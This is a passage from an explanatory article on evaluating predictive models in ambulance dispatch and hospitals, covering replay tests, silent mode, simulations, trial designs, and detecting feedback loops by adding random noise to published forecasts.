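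Analysts can use the same step to find where services share advice or components. A neighbouring ambulance service may read the same page and move its own spare crew towards Eastgate on the same night. The page may also stop updating, so that dispatchers and hospitals unknowingly act on last week's figures. For each scenario, the analysts can ask how much spare capacity the next service has, how long it would take to notice the problem, and what it could use instead. STPA doesn't supply these numbers or estimate how likely a scenario is, so the service still has to measure them.

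Some evidence suggests that STPA finds more hazards than older methods, but it is mixed. Leveson and Thomas, the method's leading advocates, report that in comparisons it found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, often involving software or cases where nothing had failed. In a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), 21 students analysed a train-door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), but STPA took beginners longer.

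*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. Both found almost all the same types of hazard. STPA found more software errors and slightly more problems in how components interact, while FMEA found more component failures. The study didn't involve a forecast that people had put to a new use. A longer list of hazards also isn't necessarily better, since the extra items may be trivial.

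Still, the way the methods work favours STPA for this problem. Analysts using FMEA examine how each component could fail, but in Millbrook no component has failed. FMEA remains the better choice for the vehicles, radios and servers, where a broken part is the most likely cause of harm.

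## Testing before the predictions drive decisions

The invented ambulance service can estimate how likely some of its STPA scenarios are before anyone depends on a forecast. Suppose the planning office builds a new model, this time for positioning vehicles, and wants to know whether dispatchers should use it. The office can run the model on old records, then on live data with the output hidden, then in a simulation of the service, and finally in a few real districts while others go without it. The district trial comes last because only it exposes patients to risk. But the first two tests can't detect a feedback loop, however long they run.

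### Replaying past data

In a replay, the office gives the model the records of past weeks in order, as if each week were new, and compares its forecasts with the events in the log. A replay can cover years in an afternoon, so it is a good way to find out whether the forecasts stay accurate through winters and epidemics and how often to retrain the model.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model that predicts at emergency triage which patients the hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017, then replayed actual records from 2018 to 2023. They measured its discrimination by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random admitted patient above a random patient who goes home (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over the six later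 years, so by this measure the model's performance had not declined. But its average daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that scores everyone too high can still rank them well, but a bed manager who adds up the scores will get the wrong total. Retraining every six months raised the AUC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

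Replaying past cases from a finished database can make a model look better than it is. If staff entered a diagnosis two days after the patient arrived, the replay may include it in the model's input for the time of arrival. Checking for this requires live data.

### Silent mode

In silent mode, the model runs on live data, but nobody sees or acts on its output. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for doing this at Stanford Health Care and a trial of 12 models on it. Each model ran when a clinician signed an order for a laboratory test and predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The eventual aim was to discourage tests with predictable results.

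The researchers first checked the models on past orders from 2015 to 2021, then ran them silently from January 11 to February 15, 2023. All 12 had a lower AUC on live data, by about 0.05 on average. These five show the range:

| Result the model predicted | AUC on past orders | AUC in silent mode |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
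| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The drop for calcium could easily be due to chance, but the drop for sodium is too large for that. Corbin and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap but don't separate their effects. Patients and medical practice may have changed since the training data was collected, some items in the research database weren't available at the time of prediction, and the fields in the two systems were imperfectly matched. A replay from the research database would miss the last two problems. Corbin and colleagues recommend that hospitals base the final decision on the silent-mode figures where they can. The computing for the whole trial cost less than $300, although the staff who set it up cost far more.

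Accuracy doesn't always fall. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) found that a model predicting deaths in hospital kept its accuracy during a silent period, but noted that it was still unclear whether the predictions would improve anything.

A silent run also lets staff estimate the workload in advance, such as how many alerts a nurse would get on a night shift. It should last long enough to include the conditions that matter, since five weeks in winter can't show how a model behaves in a heatwave. Someone also has to check that nothing is using the predictions during the run. If the planning office in the invented example wrote its new forecasts to the same database table as the old ones, a hospital program could start reading them at 06:00 the next morning.

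### Why neither test shows feedback

Suppose Fernhill's published forecast and its log have both settled at 100 calls a week. The new model, running silently, forecasts 110. Dispatchers still see the published forecast of 100, so the log again records 100 calls, and the new model's forecast is ten too high.

If the office had published the 110, the error would have depended on the feedback strength. With k = 0.3, extra cover would have raised the log to 103, for an error of seven. With k = −1.2, as when the falls team responded too strongly, the log would have dropped to 88, for an error of 22, and later swings would have been bigger. Silent mode gives an error of ten in both cases. A replay also misses this difference, because this year's model can't affect last year's log.

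The problem is worse when an old model is already driving decisions. Suppose the new model correctly forecasts 100 emergencies each for Eastgate and Millbrook. The spare vehicle is still in Eastgate because of the old forecast, so the log again shows 96 calls there and 88 in Millbrook. Judged against the log, the new model appears to be wrong by four calls in Eastgate and twelve in Millbrook, while the old one appears exactly right. An office that used the log to choose between them would keep the old model. It would need to compare both models with the hospitals' counts instead.

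Using the Stanford models would also change the records used to measure their accuracy. Once clinicians stop ordering the tests with the most predictable results, those results never reach the database, and the models' measured accuracy falls because only the hard cases are left. In the silent trial, clinicians ordered every test as usual, so neither effect could occur.

### Simulating the service

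A simulation can also include people's reactions. For Eastgate and Millbrook, a program could generate 100 emergencies a week in each district, place the spare vehicle according to the forecast, simulate which callers give up, write the log, and make the next forecast from it. Because the program creates the emergencies, it can count those that never reach the log. If the vehicle is always in Eastgate, 208 emergencies a year go unlogged there and 624 in Millbrook. If the vehicle changes district every week, 416 go unlogged in each, and the total is still 832. Moving the vehicle would be fairer, but reaching more people would take another vehicle or a different rule.

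The office can also use its STPA scenarios as test cases, for instance by freezing the simulated forecast page for a week.

The largest simulation of this sort in medicine is probably Vaid and colleagues' *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), which used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers then simulated doctors acting on the predictions. They varied how often the doctors did so and how well the treatment worked, so the results are ranges.

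They set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the outcome. They then looked at its specificity, the share of the other patients for whom it correctly raises no alarm.

| What the simulated hospital does | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Uses a mortality model, then retrains it once on the resulting records | 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model from the resulting records | 8% to 15% of specificity |
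| Uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

For example, if a model used on a ward has a specificity of 80% and loses a quarter of that, its specificity falls to 60%. Among 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, false alarms would rise from 200 to 400.

The first loss comes from naive updating, as in the emergency-admission example. In the second, preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths that would have followed from it, so the records now contain very sick patients who lived. This is easier to overlook because a team that builds a mortality model from those records may never have heard of the kidney model. In the third, a doctor changes a patient's treatment in response to one prediction, which leaves the other out of date. Fresh measurements would fix this, but Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health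 Care Setting?* notes that collecting them can be costly or impractical.

The replay of the admission model favoured retraining, but this simulation counts against it. Both results can be right, because the replay contained only outside changes and the simulation focused on reactions to the model. A hospital will have both kinds of change, in unknown proportions, and Vaid and colleagues concluded that no way of updating models works everywhere. They recommend that developers simulate their updating plan at each site before using it, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). They also want hospitals to record which patients' care the predictions influenced, because nobody can correct the training data without that record.

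The percentages from Vaid and colleagues' simulations shouldn't be read as forecasts for any particular hospital. They simulated only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care data, and they note that how well a model's recommendations work and how often staff follow them are rarely known in advance. A simulation also can't show effects that its builders left out. For example, if the ambulance office doesn't know that the hospitals read its forecast, its simulated hospitals won't react to it.

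### Choosing a comparison group

Only live use shows what staff do with a prediction, which is often less than the developers hoped. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026), a model that predicted deaths after surgery had a high AUC, but clinicians seldom acted on its predictions and the pilot showed no clinical value. Often, no treatment would clearly have changed the outcome.

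A live test needs a comparison group, and some groups are misleading. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they didn't. Cardiac arrests on the ward were about half as common in the first group (1.06% against 2.07%). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count in the second group, which makes responding look more effective than it is. Staff may also have responded less often to patients they believed they couldn't save. The study adjusted for differences between patients, but that can't remove the timing problem.

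Randomising individual patients is the usual remedy, and it works well for a pill. It can fail when patients share a vehicle or a bed. Suppose two people need the same ambulance, which reaches the first in 20 minutes and the second in 40. In a trial, the dispatcher sees a risk warning for one of them, chosen by coin toss, and sends the ambulance there first. Patients with a warning wait 20 minutes and the others wait 40, so the trial appears to show that warnings save 20 minutes. When the service then shows warnings for everybody, the average wait is 30 minutes, exactly as it was before the trial. The apparent benefit was time taken from the comparison group. (The model might still help by sending the ambulance to the sicker person first, but the trial didn't measure that.)

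Limited capacity can also hide a real benefit. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) studied programmes in which staff step in when a patient needs help, such as one in Kenya that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. They showed mathematically that if a trial recruits more patients without hiring more staff, each patient waits longer and, past a certain point, the benefit shrinks. A bigger trial can then be less likely to detect the benefit than a smaller one. For the same reason, a programme that works in a well-staffed trial may fail when a whole region uses it. Boutilier and colleagues advise researchers to report how quickly staff responded, since understaffing may explain a disappointing result.

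### Whole sites, staggered starts and on-off weeks

One solution is to randomise whole hospitals or ambulance regions, so that people who compete for the same beds or vehicles are all in the same group. The trial then needs more patients. Patients at one hospital share its doctors, equipment and neighbourhood, so their outcomes are somewhat alike, and each extra patient there adds less information than a patient from a hospital not yet in the trial.

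The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this likeness as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between sites. With m patients at each site, the variance of the result is larger than in a trial of unrelated patients by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If a trial has 12 hospitals with 500 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes at the same hospital is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. The trial's 6,000 patients then provide as much information as about 1,000 unrelated ones. Recruiting ten times as many patients at the same hospitals raises that number only to about 1,180, while doubling the number of hospitals, with 500 patients at each, raises it to about 2,000. A planner who can choose should therefore add hospitals rather than recruit more patients at each one.

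Sites can still affect one another. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (2025) explains that the study randomised neither patients nor wards because the infection spreads between patients, and staff and patients move between wards. The study instead compared the hospital before and after it began using the AI, but the "before" period coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic.

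In a staggered introduction, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the model, and the sites then begin using it in random order. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) tested a sepsis alert this way on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert first ran in silent mode, and then staff on five more wards began to see it every two months. It used a simple score from a few vital signs rather than a model trained on data, but staff had to respond to it as they would to a model's alert.

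HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reported that, among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer had bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. But emergency resuscitation calls, new kidney replacement therapy and *C. difficile* infections were more common. One guess is that more antibiotic use led to the infections. Another is that some patients who would otherwise have died lived long enough to need kidney treatment.

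The weakness of a staggered design is that most patients without the model come early and most patients with it come late. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the effect of a COVID-19 wave could be mistaken for an effect of the alert. Statistically adjusting for the date helps if the pandemic affected all the wards in much the same way.

A service with only one site can switch the model on and off for everyone, choosing the weeks at random. Patients who compete for the same ambulance are then always under the same rule. But an "on" week affects the "off" week after it. In Fernhill with k = 0.3, an error of ten calls fades to about one within two weeks, so the office could exclude the first week or two after each switch from the analysis. With k = 0.9, the same error takes 22 weeks to fall below one call. Weekly switching would also miss the reaction of the hospitals, which set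 their shifts two weeks ahead. On-off trials suit effects that appear and fade within days, and staggered introductions are better for slow ones.

### An ambulance trial in Sweden

Randomised trials of models in ambulance dispatch are rare. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (2026) found five studies of dispatch decisions, and only one was a randomised trial. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions.

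They studied shortages, defined as moments when an ambulance came free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting, and randomised each shortage rather than each patient. In half of the 1,245 shortages, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. All the patients competing for the same ambulance were therefore in the same group, which reduces the problem in the two-patient example but doesn't remove it completely, because an ambulance sent out in one shortage is unavailable for the next.

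The main measure was how often the first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by the vital signs that crews recorded on arrival rather than by the outcomes the model had learned to predict. This happened in 68.3% of shortages with the model and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have given 55.7%. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score 81% of the time when they could see the mark and 54% when they couldn't.

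Spangler and colleagues also checked waiting times, though they hadn't planned to when the trial began. The median time to dispatch for all patients was 45 minutes in both groups. For the patient who went first, it was 29 minutes with the model and 32 without. So the model seems to have improved the choice of patient without making the rest wait longer overall. The trial didn't cover the most urgent calls or the hospitals that received the patients, and it wasn't designed to test whether the model reduced deaths.

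The benefit is uncertain. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.63, and the researchers say that changing just the random numbers used to fill in missing data could change whether the result was statistically significant. They had planned to include 1,500 shortages but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Of 350 comparisons excluded because no ambulance left before the next attempt, 200 had been assigned to the group without the model, which suggests that some dispatchers tried to get round the randomisation by pressing the button again in the hope of seeing a score. To prevent this, the software gave the same patients the same assignment each time, but dispatchers could get past this by adding another patient.

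### Going live, widening use or stopping

A service should write down its criteria for keeping the model before the live test starts, and name someone who can stop the test. If it sets the criteria afterwards, people who have spent a year on the model are likely to choose ones that justify keeping it.

The invented service might require four things before a first live test. First, every known use of the forecast would need an owner and a stated decision. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) says that a tool without a linked action is rarely ready for practice. Second, the silent forecasts would need to be close enough to the hospitals' counts in each district, not only on average. Third, a forecasting error in the simulation would need to shrink even when dispatchers, hospitals and volunteers all follow the forecast every time. Fourth, dispatchers would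 need to have recently worked a few shifts without any forecast, so that the service knows it can switch the new one off.

The test itself needs measures of more than the intended benefit. *From bedside to bench* (2026) recommends looking at patients' outcomes, staff behaviour and the wider system, including harms nobody intended. With invented limits, the list could look like this:

| Measure | Widen use if | Stop if |
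|---|---|---|
| Emergencies no crew reaches, in the test districts | They fall by at least 10% | They rise by 5% |
| Emergencies no crew reaches, in neighbouring districts | They rise by less than 2% | They rise by 5% |
| Wait of the slowest tenth of callers | It is no longer than before | It grows by five minutes |
| Time to hand over a patient at hospital | It stays under 25 minutes | It passes 40 minutes for two weeks |

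If the result falls between the two limits, the service continues the test at the same size and collects more data, because an inconclusive result does not show that the model is safe. The service should also stop the test if the hospitals' counts no longer arrive, since it would then have to judge the forecast by the log again.

Expanding the trial to more districts is a new test, even with the same model. If it goes from four districts to 40, many more dispatchers will compete for the same spare vehicles, much as the navigation app stopped helping once too many drivers used it. The service could double the number of districts at each step and keep a comparison group for as long as it can. Some effects will appear only later, so monitoring has to continue after the last step.

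Stopping a test for harm should require less proof than declaring a benefit, but automatic stopping rules on every measure would end tests too often. If a service tests ten independent measures at the usual 5% level and the model affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change. Some real harms are also worth accepting. If the Saudi hospitals had agreed to switch off their sepsis alert at any rise in *C. difficile*, they would have given up a 15% reduction in the risk of death.

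## Detecting hidden feedback by adding small random changes

A trial can show that a forecast helps patients without showing how strongly the forecast affects its own later values. To measure that feedback strength, k, someone has to alter the published forecast and see how much of the change appears in later forecasts. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to do this with random changes small enough that the system can keep running as usual.

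In the invented ambulance service, the planning office would calculate its forecast for every district as usual. A program would then draw a random number for each district, add it to the forecast and publish only the sum. The office would keep the original forecasts and the random numbers (the noise) in a file that no consumer can open. A week later, it would calculate the new forecasts and check whether they are related to last week's noise. If they are, the forecast is feeding back into itself.

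### Why correlation proves nothing and noise does

Comparing each forecast with the next one would not reveal feedback, because successive forecasts would be similar even if dispatchers never saw them. Busy districts get high forecasts every week and quiet districts get low ones. A two-month flu season also keeps forecasts high within a single district.

The noise does not depend on a district's past. Suppose the program tosses a coin for each district and either adds five calls to the forecast or subtracts five. On average, the districts with an addition have the same populations, weather and emergencies as those with a subtraction. If the next forecasts for the districts with an addition are three calls higher on average, then a ten-call difference in the published forecasts caused a three-call difference in the next ones, so k is 0.3.

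The office can detect this feedback without knowing the routes it takes. If it knew every route, it could switch each one off in turn, but Wager and colleagues developed the method for large systems in which nobody can list them all. The noise reaches the dispatchers, the hospitals and the volunteers with their screenshot together, so the result includes everyone who reacts in time to affect the next forecast. The method is therefore a good way to check an inventory of the forecast's uses. If the known uses should produce a k of about 0.5 and the noise gives 0.7, somebody else is probably using the forecast, though the result won't identify them.

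If the office damps its forecasts by averaging the last published figure into the new one, half of the noise will reappear the following week even if nobody acts on it. Before adding any noise, the office should change its software to average in the original forecast instead of the published one.

### How long it takes

The estimate is the slope of a straight line that relates next week's forecasts to this week's noise:

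estimated k = covariance of the next forecast and the noise ÷ variance of the noise

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true k, is:

standard error = (natural variation ÷ size of the noise) ÷ √n

Here natural variation is the standard deviation the next forecasts would have without the noise, the size of the noise is the standard deviation of the noise, and n is the number of observations, one per district per week.

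If the natural variation is five times the noise, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 10,000 observations, since 5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.05. With 40 districts, collecting them takes 250 weeks, or nearly five years. If the noise is as large as the natural variation, 400 observations are enough, which takes ten weeks. The table assumes a natural variation of ten calls, about what chance alone produces in a district that logs 100 calls a week.

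| Size of the noise | Observations needed | Weeks for 40 districts | Forecasts that the noise changes by more than ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 calls | 10,000 | 250 | Almost none |
| 5 calls | 1,600 | 40 | 1 in 22 |
| 10 calls | 400 | 10 | 1 in 3 |

These figures leave out the permanent differences between districts. If those differences have a standard deviation of 30 calls and the office treats them as natural variation too, the total standard deviation is about 32 calls. Detecting feedback with added noise of two calls would then take 100,000 observations, or 48 years. Wager and colleagues avoid this problem by predicting each next forecast from the current one and analysing only the prediction error.

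A standard error of 0.05 gives a 95% range of about 0.1 either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to tell a k of 0.3 from zero, but the office would miss a k of 0.1 about half the time. It is also too imprecise for strong loops. If the estimate is 0.9, the true k could be 0.8, which multiplies a lasting change by five, or 1, at which the forecast never settles. Cutting the standard error to 0.01 would take 25 times as many observations, or 250 weeks even with noise of ten calls.

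The formula also assumes that the predictions come from a single period and, apart from the noise, vary independently of one another. Wager and colleagues proved it under these conditions, which ambulance districts don't meet. Pooling ten weeks already violates them, because each district appears ten times, so the numbers of weeks in the table are only a rough guide.

Neighbouring districts also share weather and vehicles, and the shared vehicles are the bigger problem. A heatwave raises calls in districts with positive and negative noise alike, so its effect mostly cancels when the office compares districts within the same week. But if a random increase in one district draws a vehicle away from the next, the second district's log falls because of the first district's noise, and an analysis that pairs each district only with its own noise will miss this.

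The office can look for such effects by also comparing each district's next forecast with the random numbers given to its neighbours, which it has on file. It could instead give the same random number to every district in a group that shares vehicles. With ten groups of four districts, this may leave only ten independent observations a week, so the ten-week test could take 40 weeks.

### Curves and jumps

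A single slope is misleading when people react at a threshold. The invented hospital program opens an extra bay whenever the published forecast passes 95. If a district's forecast is 94 and the noise has a standard deviation of two calls, the published figure passes 95 in about 31% of weeks. Suppose the extra bay gets crews back on the road sooner, which adds four calls to the log. The next forecast will be four calls higher after those weeks than after the others. In a district with a forecast of 60, the noise never pushes the published figure past 95, so the extra bay never opens. A straight line fitted to both districts would give a modest k that is wrong for each.

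Wager and colleagues therefore also fit a curve. They first estimate how the next prediction usually depends on the current one, then subtract that estimate and examine the remainder. Because the noise has moved otherwise similar cases to different published values, the remainder shows how the feedback changes from one value to another. They allowed the curve to jump at one point, where they already suspected a threshold, so the ambulance office would need some reason to suspect one at 95. The curve shows only differences in feedback between published values, so the method would not detect an effect that added five calls whatever the forecast.

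### Evidence from simulations

Wager and colleagues call their main test a pilot study, but it used simulated feedback and added no noise to live predictions. They took about 100,000 records from the logs of a search engine's classifier, trained the model on half of them, and simulated feedback on the other half. To do this, they used half a dozen rules that raised some of the model's inputs by a random amount after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not fit its assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction.

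They concluded that the noise can generally be smaller than a predictor's natural variation. This is reasonable for a search engine. If it makes 100,000 independent predictions in a period, noise a fifth as large as the natural variation gives a standard error of 0.016 from that period alone. The ambulance service would need 2,500 weeks to collect as many observations.

Chamandy and colleagues simulated 100,000 predictions a week for a year without retraining the model. The feedback slope was 0.3. Each week their program added noise, estimated the feedback and subtracted it from the next predictions. With noise of 0.1, on a scale where the outcomes' own random variation was 1, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, and the error then fell quickly but unsteadily. Noise of 0.7 was "about right". Noise of 1.3 made the early predictions poor, and the later ones were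 not steady enough to compensate. The best level was therefore far from tiny, even in ideal conditions where the simulated feedback followed exactly the straight line that the correction assumed.

Subtracting the feedback would not correct the ambulance forecast. In Fernhill, where the forecast settles at 100 and k is 0.3, subtracting the feedback gives 70, the number that would be logged if the forecast brought no vehicles there. This is even further than 100 from the district's 150 emergencies.

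As of late 2026, there seems to be no published field test of the method, in a critical service or anywhere else. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) wrote that they knew of no dataset built to study predictions that change their own outcomes. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (November 2026) still tests its methods on synthetic data and a partly synthetic example about helping students at risk of low achievement.

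*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes the closest live experiment to this method. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average. The experiment measured how rankings affect clicks but not how those clicks affect later rankings, so it covers only half of a feedback loop. It shows that randomising a live system's output can work in practice, at least when a bad random change wastes only a few seconds of someone's time.

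### When randomising is unacceptable

Adding noise does the least harm when a forecast is already imprecise and no one's care depends on a single figure. If the hypothetical ambulance forecast is typically off by ten calls, adding noise of two calls raises the typical error to about 10.2. Adding noise of ten calls raises it to about 14, and some districts would lose ambulance cover because of the noise.

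In triage, random noise can seriously harm a patient even if the average error is small. Suppose a hospital alerts staff when a patient's risk score reaches 65, and it adds noise with a standard deviation of two points to each score. A patient who scores 68 would miss the alert about one time in 15. If that patient died, the hospital would have known that the score was above its own threshold and hidden this from the nurse. It could hardly defend this by saying that a false alarm had helped another patient.

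Gower-Winter and Krempl's test goes further by replacing the predictions altogether. Before anyone uses a model, each case gets a "yes" or "no" by coin toss, and the researchers compare the outcomes of the two groups. If 10% of people have the outcome after a "no" and 12% after a "yes", their formula gives a sample size of about 1,880 people per group. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it requires about 3,840 people per group. Random predictions might be tolerable for recommending clothes, but no hospital should use them to decide between curative and palliative care, which is one of the researchers' own examples.

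They conclude that it may be inappropriate to use a model at all when the effects are subtle, testing is costly or unethical, and no other method can detect the effects. This seems too strict as a general rule, since a k of 0.05 enlarges a lasting change by only about 5%. The conclusion is more persuasive when the outcome is death, because an effect too small to detect could still kill people.

Withholding a true score is easier to justify than showing a false one. In the Swedish ambulance trial, Spangler and colleagues withheld some scores without altering any, so patients in the comparison group got the usual service. A committee monitored safety. The ethics authority waived advance consent, though patients could withdraw later. The same approach would suit many hospital models whose benefit is still unproven.

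Keeping the noise secret is a separate problem. Chamandy and colleagues wrote of "secretly" adding it, so that other teams saw only the altered values. A nurse who discovered this might reasonably stop trusting the score. A service can announce that its published figures contain small random changes without revealing what the changes are. People may then rely on the forecast a little less during the test, which would make k look smaller.

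After an independent review, the invented service could reasonably start with noise of two calls and leave out any district with only one crew. It has to choose these districts before drawing the random numbers, because if it discards dangerous-looking draws afterwards, the remaining draws are no longer random.

### Thresholds, held-out districts and past outages

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) showed why a service that cannot add noise usually cannot find the feedback in its existing records either. If a model always gives identical patients the same prediction, the records contain no identical patients with different predictions to compare. One exception is when staff see only a category, such as high or low risk. Two patients on either side of the cutoff can be almost the same, yet staff treat them differently. Even then,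 the hospital must have saved the predictions, which is a good reason to archive every published prediction from the first day.

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used such a cutoff at Stanford Hospital. A commercial model scored patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a score of 65 triggered an alert to the nurse and doctor, who then met to discuss the patient. The researchers compared patients whose highest score was just below 65 with those just above it. At the cutoff, the alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points. The model predicts nearly the same events, so this is an example of a self-defeating prediction.

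The result is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 20.1 points. Only 963 of the 9,938 patients had scores close enough to 65 to be in the main analysis, and when the researchers included patients more than nine points away, the range included zero. They also ran the same analysis on patients whose scores nobody saw and found no significant jump at 65, as would be expected if seeing the scores caused the jump.

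Feedback can bias this kind of study too. The researchers grouped patients by their highest score. If an alert led to treatment that kept a patient's later scores down, it would also change that highest score. The researchers looked for an unusual cluster of patients at the cutoff and did not find one.

More data may not help much, because only the cases near the cutoff are informative. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses records of over 200,000 students from a system that warns schools which students may drop out. Being in a higher risk category seemed to raise a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the uncertainty range was −2% to 12%.

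A hospital can improve on adding noise to every score by randomising alerts only near the threshold. It might toss a coin to decide whether to alert staff about each patient who scores between 64 and 66, and always alert them about patients who score higher. This is easier to defend because the hospital rarely has any evidence that an alert is right at 65.5 and wrong at 64.5. The results still apply only to patients near the threshold.

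Alternatively, the invented service could hold out eight of its 40 districts, placing vehicles there by a fixed rota that ignores the forecast. Over a year or two, this would also reveal slow effects, such as dispatchers losing their knowledge of the other districts. But with only eight districts held out, chance could have a large effect on the comparison. If the districts' yearly averages drift by about five calls a week for unrelated reasons, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four calls a week between the two groups, and more weeks of data would not reduce it much. The eight districts also must not share vehicles with the rest.

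The office can study past outages without running a new experiment. Suppose the forecast page once failed for six weeks, and the dispatchers moved the spare vehicle between Eastgate and Millbrook every week. If each district then logged an average of 92 calls a week, instead of 96 and 88, that would be good evidence that the forecast had created the gap. But if the dispatchers remembered Eastgate as the busier district and left the vehicle there, the log would not have changed, and the office could wrongly conclude that there was no feedback loop. Outages also tend to come at bad times, such as during storms, when emergencies are unusual.

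A threshold change is often better, because its date is known and it affects only some people. If a hospital lowered its alert threshold from 65 to 60 in March, it could compare patients who scored between 60 and 65 before and after the change. The same comparison for patients who scored between 55 and 60 would show whether something else had changed at the same time.

### Loops that stay hidden

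A test with small noise measures only how people react to small changes, and they may not react at all. With forecasts of 96 and 88 and noise of two calls in each, Millbrook's published figure would overtake Eastgate's about once in 430 weeks. A test lasting 250 weeks would probably never move the spare vehicle, so the office would find no feedback in the districts where it matters most. With noise of ten calls, the order would change in about 29% of weeks, and the office would soon detect the feedback.

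Detecting slow reactions requires a different design. The hospitals in the invented region set their shifts two weeks ahead, so their response comes too late to affect the next forecast. The office can detect that response by comparing the noise with the forecast three weeks later. If the dispatchers' loop of 0.3 were the only one, just 2.7% of the noise would remain by then, so a clearly larger share would suggest a slower loop.

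Weekly random changes don't work for detecting feedback when a hospital closes a night shift after a year of low forecasts. Over 52 weeks, random changes of two calls typically average out to less than a third of a call, which no manager would notice. The office could keep each random change in place for several months, but each district would then get only a few a year, and a new housing estate in one district could obscure their effect.

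*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea in simulations. The method forces one prediction on some groups of cases and the opposite on others, then swaps them after a set time. It detected more feedback when the periods between swaps were longer. But it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback, although its significance threshold was 1%. Using it would also mean publishing deliberately wrong predictions for months, which rules it out for most critical services.

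Adding noise to each district's forecast separately also misses feedback loops that run through the regional total. Suppose the ambulance service hires crews according to the sum of all 40 forecasts. Random changes of two calls in each district alter a total of 4,000 by only about 13 calls, which is too little to change hiring. Even if hiring did change, it would affect every district at once, leaving no difference between districts to compare. Near-threshold studies also miss this loop, as do comparisons with held-out districts if new crews serve them too. To find it, the office would have to raise or lower all the forecasts together, which gives one observation a week instead of 40. Even with noise as large as the natural variation in the total, reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years.

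## Reading accuracy figures when decisions change outcomes

When people act on a model's predictions, good decisions can lower its accuracy figures and bad decisions can raise them, so watching accuracy more closely won't necessarily help. The usual check on a model in use is to compare its predictions with outcomes month by month and investigate if accuracy drops, and few services will ever add random changes to a live forecast. Many models don't get even the usual check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

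### Why a useful warning looks wrong

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 200 patients into two groups of 100 by risk of kidney injury. Without early treatment, 40 patients in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group suffer an injury, and the model's AUC is 0.70. The hospital then starts treating the whole high-risk group early, and only 15 of them suffer an injury. Total injuries halve from 50 to 25, but the AUC drops to 0.56 and the model's precision (the share of high-risk patients who suffer an injury) drops from 40% to 15%. A manager who saw only the AUC and precision might well switch the model off.

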